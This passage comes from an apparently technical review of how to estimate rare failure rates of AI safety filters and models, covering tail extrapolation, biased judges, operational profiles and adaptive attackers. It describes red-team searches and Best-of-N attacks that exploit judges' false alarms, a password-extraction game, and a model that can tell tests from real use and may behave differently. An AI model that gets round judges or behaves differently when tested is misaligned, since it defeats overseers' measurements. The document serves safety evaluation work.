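Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 requests that tried to draw out the answer. The researchers made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

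The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

However, the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Even if every forecast within a factor of ten had been off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 requests to about 22 with 1,000.

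The aggregate risk forecasts matter more for estimating the failure rate. Forecasts based on 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average for deployments of up to 500,000 requests. When the aggregate risk is small, it is close to n · r, so r is off by about the same factor. For the hypothetical filter from earlier, a true rate of 3 in 100,000 would be estimated as 0.15 or 60 in 100,000.

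Most of these tests also used a narrow definition of failure. For the worst-query and aggregate forecasts, p was the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence. A program can calculate this probability without sampling any answers, but a model could give the same information in many other ways. The behaviour frequency tests used the probability of a single key word, given the words before it in the sentence. Those forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average.

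A smaller test came closer to real failures. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as a failure if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The worst-query forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with about three for assuming that the worst deployment request would be no riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set. When no evaluation request had a p above 0.5 but some deployment request did, the line predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the deployment sets had at most 10,000 requests, and the highest probabilities were large enough that the forecasts had less room to be wrong.

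Extrapolation also saves much less testing when each request is sampled repeatedly. Taking 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests means generating and judging 100,000 answers. In the worked example, a developer who instead sent 100,000 different requests once each would see at least five failures on average, enough to estimate the rate roughly without extrapolation.

The method therefore needs a way to measure p that takes less compute. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling less from requests that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest, or using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling and report that their per-query estimates, combined with extreme value theory, predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen requests.

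In all of Jones and colleagues' tests, the evaluation and deployment requests came from the same generator, so the errors above don't include the effect of any change in the mix of requests between testing and deployment.

### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse why the worst-query forecast goes wrong. Apart from a remainder that is small for some distributions, they split the error into three parts:

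forecast − actual = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds

**Rank noise** comes from assigning each score a frequency by its rank. The riskiest of 1,000 tested requests might be a 1-in-300 request or a 1-in-5,000 one. On a logarithmic scale, its true frequency is on average lower than the one assigned by rank, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail would be right for a deployment 2.7 times as large. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time. A different formula for the frequencies removes the bias but not the noise.

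**Curvature** means the true scores don't follow a straight line. In the worked example, −log p might shrink by a third between the two measured requests, but then by only a quarter over the next tenfold step and a fifth over the one after that. The 1-in-100,000 request would then have a p of 0.06, about half the forecast. If the true scores rose faster than the line, the forecast would be too low.

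**Missing kinds** are types of request that appear in deployment but not in the test. Suppose type A requests make up 1 in 10,000 of the hypothetical filter's traffic, and the filter fails on 10% of them. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including no type A requests, while 100,000 real requests include about ten. The scores of the tested requests could lie on a perfectly straight line even if the test included no type A requests. This error always makes the forecast too low.

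Schwarzer and Niekum then checked the forecasts on real ChatGPT prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They used eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and defined p as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The smallest ratio came from the 1-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 3 family and the largest from that family's biggest model, but there was no consistent trend with size across the eleven models.

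These figures are for the least favourable deployment sizes and a very small test. The ten highest of 44 scores are almost a quarter of the sample, too large a share to count as a tail. But errors persisted in larger tests. In a separate analysis of a similar offensive-word score on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum kept the deployment set ten times as large as the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that some scores level off near an upper limit while the line continues past it. Since the direction of the error can change with the size of the test, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

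### Training a model to be predictable

If common requests reveal little about rare ones, a better way of fitting the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose changing the model so that its rare failures follow the line. They prefer extrapolation to deliberately causing failures because severe failures could be dangerous even during a test.

During training, the program repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to the test set, measures how far the line is from the highest deployment scores, and adjusts the model to reduce that error. A model could also become predictable by becoming riskier overall. To discourage this, the main version of the method ignores upward adjustments to individual scores.

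The main language model experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had a secret password and was told never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so the error itself was about eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret and correcting the forecast without changing the model each reduced the squared error less than 6-fold.

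The model's highest probability of revealing a held-out password also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training. In a different experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps in a simple grid, the squared error fell 14-fold, but training the agent directly for better performance reduced it 15-fold.

A developer may want accurate forecasts without changing the model this much, for example to keep earlier tests of the model valid. A gentler version of the training keeps risk scores close to their original values. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, so the forecasts were only about twice as accurate as before.

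Training against a score can also go wrong while the score improves. In the first runs on real prompts, the forecasts improved at every model size, but the models had stopped working. When Schwarzer and Niekum checked some of the models on ordinary prompts, they got mostly rows of asterisks. A penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been acting at the wrong point in the response. They don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

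Another risk is that a model learns to reveal the password later in its answer, since the score covers only the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the harder game. The original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled answers, and the trained model in none.

The more fundamental limitation is that training requires examples of the rare requests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new prompts, but always of the kinds used in training. If a developer has never thought of type C, the weakness that the tester's list of features couldn't express, there is no reason to expect training to bring type C failures onto the line.

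### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

A developer can also extrapolate across models instead of across requests. To choose a good proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues blended a model with a copy that refuses less often. A developer could measure how often several such blends answer one request harmfully, plot the logarithm of that rate against the original model's share of the blend, and extend the resulting line to the original model alone.

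Suppose that a blend with one quarter of the original fails 10% of the time, and a blend with equal parts of the original and the copy fails 1% of the time. If each further quarter of the original also divides the rate by ten, the original fails 0.01% of the time. With 5,000 answers from each blend, the standard error would be about 43% of the estimate. Sampling the original directly would take about 54,000 answers for the same precision, over five times as many as the two blends together.

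The main difficulty is that the less safe copy may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives harmful instructions bluntly once in 10 million answers and as part of a story once in 100,000. When the copy gives them, it usually does so bluntly and almost never in a story. Nearly all the failures in the blends are then blunt. The line could predict the original's rate of blunt failures perfectly and still underestimate its total failure rate by a factor of about 100. Importance sampling has the same weakness, but extrapolation also relies on the line being straight.

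Even a correct result applies only to one request. It could replace repeated sampling for measuring p, but the developer would still need a representative sample of requests to estimate the deployment failure rate.

### Why a genetic search can't supply the scores

A genetic search produces many near-failures, but their ranks can't be used to fit a line that relates each level of risk to how common it is among real requests. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest score belongs to roughly a 1-in-100 request. A genetic search breeds requests to score highly, so its tenth-highest score could belong to a 1-in-a-billion request.

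Suppose a tester runs a search of 1,000 tests on the filter from the worked example and treats the results as a random sample. The search has raised the p of the apparent 1-in-100 request to 0.1 and that of the apparent 1-in-1,000 request to 0.2. The line then gives a p of 0.46 for the 1-in-100,000 request, instead of 0.13. These scores would also imply that the riskiest 1% of requests cause at least 100 failures per 100,000 requests, 20 times the true figure.

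Searching through variants of one successful test causes a different error. If the ten highest scores belong to near-copies of a single request, all with a p of about 0.1, the fitted line is almost flat. It would forecast a p of about 0.1 for requests of any rarity, even if some are much riskier. The theory also assumes independent draws, and these ten scores contain little more information than one.

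Another obstacle is that a search like STELLAR scores each test by a judge's rating of a single answer, which isn't a failure probability. A tester could measure p afterwards by sampling many new answers to each request, but this would not show how common the requests are.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss other failures. They suggest weighing these weaknesses against the assumptions behind extrapolation.

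The two methods can still support each other. If a search finds a type A request with a p of 10%, far above anything on the fitted line, the developer has reason to suspect that the test sample left out a kind of request. The developer then has to find out how common such requests are.

Forecasts can also help a tester decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap or an expensive model for writing attacks. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Forecasting worked here because each model's requests were independent draws from a fixed distribution.

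A tester could also fit the line to targeted tests if they were drawn from a proposal distribution with known probabilities. The tester would then add up importance weights, instead of counting ranks, to estimate the share of real traffic above each score. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tried this. After a genetic search, importance sampling would again require a second stage of fresh tests.

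## How far do errors in judging failures distort the estimate?

Every method so far needs a verdict on each test, and the worked examples assumed that every verdict was right. Real judges miss some failures and flag some safe answers as failures. Because safe answers far outnumber failures, a judge that is good enough for comparing models can still make an estimate of a rare failure rate hundreds of times too high.

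### Why false alarms dominate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers (its false-alarm rate). A tester uses it to compare two models on harmful requests, where one model fails 20% of the time and the other 40%. The judge flags 18.8% and 36.6% of their answers, so the comparison is about right.

The tester then runs the same judge on 100,000 real requests to the hypothetical filter from earlier, whose deployment failure rate is 3 in 100,000. On average, the judge flags 2.7 of the three failures and about 1,000 safe answers. The measured rate is therefore 1.003%, which is 334 times the true rate. A filter with ten times as many failures would measure 1.027%, so this method would barely distinguish the two filters.

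If r is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

m = s · r + f · (1 − r)

A judge that misses half of all failures only halves the estimate, but a judge with false-alarm rate f adds almost f to it, however small the true failure rate r is. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false.

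Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate how often the judge would flag an answer in deployment, which here is still 1%, so they don't correct for the judge's errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for r:

r = (m − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges. In the example, the correction gives exactly 3 in 100,000, but even a tiny error in f makes the estimate badly wrong.

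| False-alarm rate the tester assumes | Corrected estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.99% | 14 |
| 1.00% (correct) | 3 |
| 1.01% | −8 |

The tester therefore has to know f to a precision close to the failure rate itself. Even a very imprecise corrected estimate, with a standard error as large as the failure rate, would take human labels on about 14 million safe answers. Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling 33,000 answers and counting the failures.

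Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive when a judge calibrated on human labels gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. If failures are rare and the limit being tested is close to the true rate, their condition is approximately

(s − f)² > s(1 − s) + f(1 − f)/r

With a sensitivity of 90%, f must be below about 0.72 times the failure rate, or 2 in 100,000 for the hypothetical filter. The calculation is rough because it uses approximations from Feng and colleagues, who warn that these may lose precision when failures are rare.

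Developers might want to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for later models, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can mislead. He measures judge quality by J, which is s − f. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from one model and 0.53 for answers from another. In one subject, a comparison with shared calibration confidently favoured the wrong model. He recommends checking J for each model, but shared calibration can still mislead when J is high if failures are rare. The judge in the example has a J of 0.89. If its false-alarm rate differed between two filters by just 0.01 percentage points, the corrected rates would still be off by 11 in 100,000.

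### A few human labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference combines human and machine labels without estimating s and f separately. In the version Fiedler describes, the estimate is

h + λ (m − m′)

where h is the failure rate in a small human-labelled sample, m′ is the share of that sample the judge flags, and m is the share it flags in a much larger sample. The judge's average error cancels in m − m′. The tester chooses λ to minimise the variance.

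This works well when the judge's verdicts closely match the human ones. In the example, false alarms outnumber the failures by so much that the best λ is about 0.003, and the judge's labels reduce the variance by only 0.2%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the labels would reduce it by about 66%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and uses the human labels to restrict those error rates to plausible ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% with separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence. The gains are modest, and the method needs some failures among the human-labelled answers. A random sample of 10,000 answers from the hypothetical filter would contain no failures 74% of the time, and would then give no information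 about the judge's sensitivity.

Most such methods also assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A genetic search violates this assumption.

### What human review can and can't fix

People's time is better spent reviewing everything the judge flags. The judge flags about 1,003 of every 100,000 requests, and accurate reviewers would reject the 1,000 false alarms and confirm the 2.7 real failures, on average. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 3.7 million tests, but people would read only the 37,000 or so answers that are flagged.

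But reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 10 false failures to the 2.7 real ones, so someone else should check every confirmed failure. Reviewers may also overlook failures because only 0.27% of the cases in the tester's queue are real failures. In a field experiment, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of positive cases when those were rarer. Pooling several people's judgments mostly helped, but it did not reduce misses in one condition with 10% positive cases, where individuals already missed more than half of them.

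Reviewing flagged answers also doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed. In the example, about 1 in 330,000 unflagged answers is a missed failure. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged answers and find no failure, the 3/n rule only gives an upper limit of 30 missed failures per 100,000 answers, so the judge could be catching just 8% of failures. Estimating how often the judge misses failures is therefore the same rare-event problem as estimating the failure rate itself, except that missed failures are even rarer.

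The tester could instead measure the judge's sensitivity on failures from a search, but the mix of failures there differs from the mix in deployment. Suppose the judge catches 95% of type A failures and 50% of type B failures. It would catch 93% of the 84 failures in the earlier search, 80 of which were type A. In deployment, where type B failures are twice as common as type A failures, it would catch only 65%. Using the 93% figure to correct the deployment estimate would leave it 30% too low. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by measuring error rates on subsamples drawn with the same known probabilities as the main sample.

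### How accurate safety judges are

Two studies of 2025 give enough detail to calculate both error rates against human labels.

| Study | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* (2025) | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) |

The second paper reports much lower rates, 3.7% and 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 answers it checked. In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, a study of models that take audio input, the model clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger.

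These rates come from tests with many unsafe answers, so they probably overstate false alarms on ordinary traffic, where most answers are on harmless topics. Cunningham and colleagues' filter, for instance, flags only 0.05% of production traffic. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still add 50 false failures per 100,000 requests to the hypothetical filter's three real ones.

Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, compared judges' verdicts with reference labels, samples of which experts had audited. When the questions were in their original form, most judges' verdicts rarely conflicted with the labels, but one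 judge's did so in 32% of cases on unethical content and 95% on violence and terrorism.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers produced by attacks on four open models, and found that four safety judges did little better than chance on average. However, the study labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore applies to suspicious-looking answers, which are the kind a search produces. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful, though its text mistakenly gives 22% as the share that were harmless. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

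### When a search exploits the judge

A genetic search favours tests with bad safety scores, whether the score comes from a real failure or a judging error. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of refusals that explain the danger at length, but only 0.1% of other safe answers. If such refusals make up 3% of safe answers, the overall false-alarm rate is about 1%. The search will copy requests that draw these refusals because the judge often flags them as failures. Once these requests fill the population, the false-alarm rate is 30%, and a correction based on 1% leaves nearly all the false alarms in the count.

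Simply trying many times has a similar effect. A judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack called Best-of-N disproportionately exploited false alarms. The attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Another attack in the study used the judge's verdicts directly to improve its prompts.

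STELLAR has the same weakness. Sorokin and colleagues tested possible judges on 1,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs from the public dataset BeaverTails and reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for sensitivity). The best F1 for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge they chose, scored 0.79.

An F1 score of 79% could mean that precision and recall are both 79%, in which case about one in five reported failures would be false. It could also mean that the judge detected every failure but 35% of its flags were false, or that all its flags were correct but it missed 35% of failures.

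F1 doesn't determine the false-alarm rate either. If half the benchmark pairs were unsafe and precision and recall were equal, the false-alarm rate would be 21%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then lower STELLAR's failure ratio for GPT-5-chat from 27% to about 10%, but raise the ratio for Mistral 7B from 80% to slightly over 100%, which is impossible. So we can't simply apply the benchmark's error rates to every model's answers. Someone would have to label a sample of the failures from each search, and Sorokin and colleagues report no such human check in their safety study.

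Judging errors also make the comparison between methods less certain. GPT-4o-mini both guided STELLAR's search and gave the final verdicts, so STELLAR could exploit its errors in a way random search could not. Some of STELLAR's 2.2-fold lead may therefore be false alarms. A blind human review of equal-sized samples of reported failures from each method would show how much.

### When the definition changes the forecast

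Even with a perfect judge, a forecast depends on what counts as a failure, and the effect can be large. In February 2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* sampled 100 answers to each of 90 prompts, or 9,000 per model, at temperature zero. It then forecast incidents per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
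|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the choice of definition changes Gemma's forecast by a factor of up to 3.6 and GPT-OSS's by up to 6.2. Most of Gemma's failures under the wider definitions come from a rule that any answer to a prompt with harmful intent counts as a failure unless it explicitly refuses, even if the answer is safe and ethical. The first row suits a developer concerned only with dangerous instructions.

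The judge was again GPT-4o-mini. The study describes a manual review of 100 outputs but gives no error rates. If the judge wrongly called 1% of harmless answers harmful, almost four fifths of the 1,262 incidents forecast for GPT-OSS would be false alarms. The forecasts also apply only to queries like the 90 test prompts, which cover categories of risk rather than ordinary use.

### Reducing the errors

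A second judge can remove many false alarms if its errors differ from the first judge's. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe only if at least two of three judges flag it. The table applies such rules to 100,000 requests sent to the hypothetical filter, assuming each judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Rule for counting a failure | False alarms | Failures caught, out of 3 |
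|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| Two of three flag it, independent errors | 30 | 2.9 |
| Both of two flag it, independent errors | 10 | 2.4 |
| Both of two flag it, errors correlated at 0.43 | 436 | 2.5 |

The correlation of 0.43 comes from the earlier calculation for the misses of two language-model gates. Judges built on similar models may therefore remove little more than half of the false alarms. Even independent judges leave more false alarms than failures, but people then have far fewer answers to review. The tester should choose the second judge before seeing the results and should not use it to guide the search.

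Human reviewers should work blind, so that the judge's verdict doesn't influence theirs. In *SARSteer*, reviewers knew neither the verdict nor which model and defence had produced the answer. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers blind and agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But 185 answers, chosen to include extra unsafe ones, can't show whether a judge's false-alarm rate on real traffic is below 2 in 100,000.

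Importance sampling makes it practical to have people review every answer, flagged or not. The earlier plan for the hypothetical filter used only 1,000 tests and produced about 54 failures, so reviewers could measure the judge's misses on the known types directly. Answers with large weights are the most important to check. In that plan, each test of ordinary traffic had a weight of about 10, so one safe answer wrongly confirmed as a failure would add a percentage point to the estimate. Similarly, when their measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues label the same sample again and send the violations with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

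## Do the test requests resemble what users and attackers send?

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate can be far off if the test requests differ from the ones people send. The deployment failure rate weights each request by its share of real traffic, D(x), and the worked examples mostly treat those shares as known. A developer has to estimate them from records of past use, which leave out some users and go out of date. The records are least useful for predicting attackers, who change their requests in response to the filter.

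### The operational profile

Software engineers call an estimate of D(x) an operational profile. Musa (1993) defines it in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. Slides from Musa (1999) show part of one for a telephone service. Voice calls that don't involve a pager make up 18% of the service's operations when answered and 17% when unanswered, and fax calls make up 15%.

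A telephone service has a limited number of operations, all known to its designers, but a chatbot in effect has only one, answering text. Its profile therefore has to describe the text and the circumstances in which people send it. Besides topic and language, the profile needs to cover phrasing, since one of Angell and colleagues' rewordings raised a request's estimated risk about 300-million-fold. It also needs to cover conversation length, because people can work towards harmful content over several turns. If the model can use tools, the profile should include which tools it has and what they return.

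A profile should also record repeated attempts by the same person. Ten type A requests to the hypothetical filter could come from ten people who try once each or from one person who tries ten times. In both cases the filter fails on one request on average. But in the first case an average of one person gets harmful content, while in the second the only person trying has a 65% chance of getting it. Someone who stops after succeeding also sends fewer requests to a weak filter than to a strong one, so improving the filter changes the traffic.

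No developer can estimate the probability of every possible request. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, divide the inputs into categories and estimate only the share of each category, which takes far less data. They assume that the mix of inputs within a category stays the same when the shares change. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, because a wording that gets past the filter can become popular among people who send type B requests. Type B's share can then stay at 1 in 1,000 while its failure probability rises.

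### What an error in the profile does to the estimate

The tester who estimated a rate of 3 in 100,000 assumed that 1 in 10,000 requests is type A and 1 in 1,000 is type B. The table shows the true rate if the actual shares are higher.

| Error in the assumed shares | True failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Type A is ten times as common | 12 |
| Type B is ten times as common | 21 |
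| Both are ten times as common | 30 |

The 95% interval from the earlier plan of 1,000 targeted tests, 1.7 to 4.3 in 100,000, covers none of these errors.

Studies of ordinary software disagree about how much errors in the operational profile affect reliability estimates. Pietrantuono and colleagues report that in 99.4% of the cases Musa examined, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. But Chen, Mathur and Rego found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile (*A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*).

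The two results are compatible if the programs differed in how evenly their failures were spread. Suppose testers assume that a program's two operations are equally common, and the operations fail 1.0 and 1.2 times in 1,000 runs. If the second actually makes up 60% of use, the program's failure rate is less than 2% higher than they estimated. A safety filter, by contrast, never fails on most requests and fails fairly often on a few rare types, so an error in the share of a rare type causes a nearly proportional error in the estimate.

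The shares are also uncertain because they come from a sample. Suppose the developer classifies 10,000 real requests and finds one of type A and ten of type B, as expected. Even if the developer knew both failure probabilities exactly, counts this small would give the estimated rate a standard error of 39%. Combined with the 23% from the targeted tests, the total standard error would be about 46%. Classifying 100,000 requests would reduce the total to 26%, and would take fairly little computation because the model doesn't have to answer them. Pietrantuono and colleagues include this uncertainty by replacing each fixed share with a probability distribution, which they update as they observe more real use.

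### Where the requests can come from

A developer or outside tester can draw requests from four main sources.

| Source | Main advantage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | Anyone can use them | Age, volunteers only, little tool use |
| Beta tests | Real people using the new model | Few and selected testers, short duration |
| Production samples | Large and recent | Privacy exclusions, available only to the developer |
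| Simulated users | Can cover uses that don't exist yet | Shares are guesses, and the model may recognise a test |

**Public chat logs.** Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well these conversations substitute for current ones. They took about 100,000 of them, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer to each, and compared how often 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour occurred in those answers and in production.

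In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of 11 of the production rate. For the hypothetical filter, an error that large could make a rate of 3 in 100,000 look like 0.3 or 33 in 100,000. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the other categories. WildChat has little material of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People with something to hide may also be less willing to share their transcripts.

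Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test and deployment requests, but not for changes over time. A beta test may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If 1,000 testers send 20 requests each, the hypothetical filter has a 55% chance of not failing once. Testers whom the developer has invited and can identify also have a good reason not to send type B requests.

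Production samples are the best source of ordinary requests, but privacy rules and technical limits remove part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business customers on the Enterprise plan, API requests, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files.

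The missing traffic could matter a lot if people with harmful aims prefer those routes. Suppose it makes up a fifth of all requests and type B is ten times as common there as in the sample. The sample would give a rate of 3 in 100,000, but the rate over all traffic would be 6.6 in 100,000.

Samples of production conversations also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

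**Simulated users.** A language model can play the user, which is useful for a product that has no traffic yet. However, the tested model may recognise the conversation as a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

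One way to check a simulation is to test whether a model can tell it from the real thing. In a study of coding agents, one language model imitated the responses of the agents' tools, and another was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the imitating model got access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses.

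The same check could show whether individual simulated users are realistic, but not whether each type of request appears as often as it does in deployment. A simulation that produced convincing type B requests, but ten times too few of them, would pass the check and still underestimate the failure rate sevenfold.

### Attackers who adapt

All four sources assume that the filter doesn't affect which requests people send. This is reasonable for someone asking for a recipe, but not for an attacker, who responds to a refusal by trying something else.

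Suppose the developer repairs type A completely. If the mix of requests stayed the same, the failure rate would fall from 3 to 2 in 100,000. But the people who used to send type A requests, which made up 1 in 10,000 of the traffic, may now look for another weakness. If they all switch to type C, on which the filter fails half the time, the rate rises to 7 in 100,000. The repair was still worthwhile because it removed a real weakness, but the developer could not have predicted the new rate from any rate measured before the repair.

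Replaying old conversations doesn't show how attackers would adapt to a new model, because the replay keeps requests they worded to get past the previous one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating one answer may not capture how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

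A genetic search models a persistent attacker better than naive sampling does. Both keep the attempts that came closest to succeeding, vary them and try again. This distorts the search's mix of requests, so its failure ratio can't be used as a deployment rate, but the distortion is part of what a tester wants when imitating an attacker. The resemblance is only rough, because a search that uses a classifier's internal score has better information than an outsider, and a skilled person may think of approaches that the search's features can't express.

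For attackers, it makes more sense to measure the effort needed to cause a failure than the share of requests that fail. The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts, which averages 10 for someone who keeps sending type A requests and 50 for type B. A tester can repeat a search several times and report the median number of tests before the first failure, along with the number of runs that found no failures.

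Human testers' effort is usually measured in hours of expert work, and the calculation has to include the people who did not succeed. Suppose 20 experts each have up to 40 hours, and four of them get past the filter after 10, 15, 25 and 30 hours. Those four average 20 hours each. But the other 16 worked 640 hours without success, so the group worked 720 hours for four successes, or 180 hours per success. If nobody had succeeded in the full 800 hours, the 3/n rule would give a lower limit of about 270 hours per success at 95% confidence.

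These figures assume that a tester's fortieth hour of work is as likely to succeed as the first. Later hours would be more productive if testers learned as they worked, and less productive if they ran out of ideas. Anyone publishing such a figure should also state the testers' skill, what feedback they had, and whether success meant one harmful answer or a method that works on many requests.

The effort needed for an attack can be combined with assumptions about attackers to estimate how many will succeed. If a success takes 180 hours on average, an attacker who gives up after 20 hours has about a 10% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 such attackers work separately, roughly 100 will succeed. If they share what they learn, one success, after about 180 hours of combined work, could be enough for all of them. It would therefore be better for a developer to report a failure rate for ordinary traffic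 and a separate effort figure for attackers, since a single average would hide both.

### How Pinterest measures a live system

After release, a developer can sample real requests, including those from attackers who have adapted. The fullest published account of this kind of sampling is about Pinterest rather than a language model. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest measures, every day, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. User reports are a poor substitute for sampling because confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the measured rates.

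The method is importance sampling. Existing safety models give each post a risk score s, and a program samples posts with a probability proportional to

w = (views)^ν · (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the sample, and the small constant ε keeps posts with very low scores from dropping out. Posts with no score get the day's median score. To sample from a stream of billions of views, the program gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the posts with the lowest results, so it never has to hold the full list in memory.

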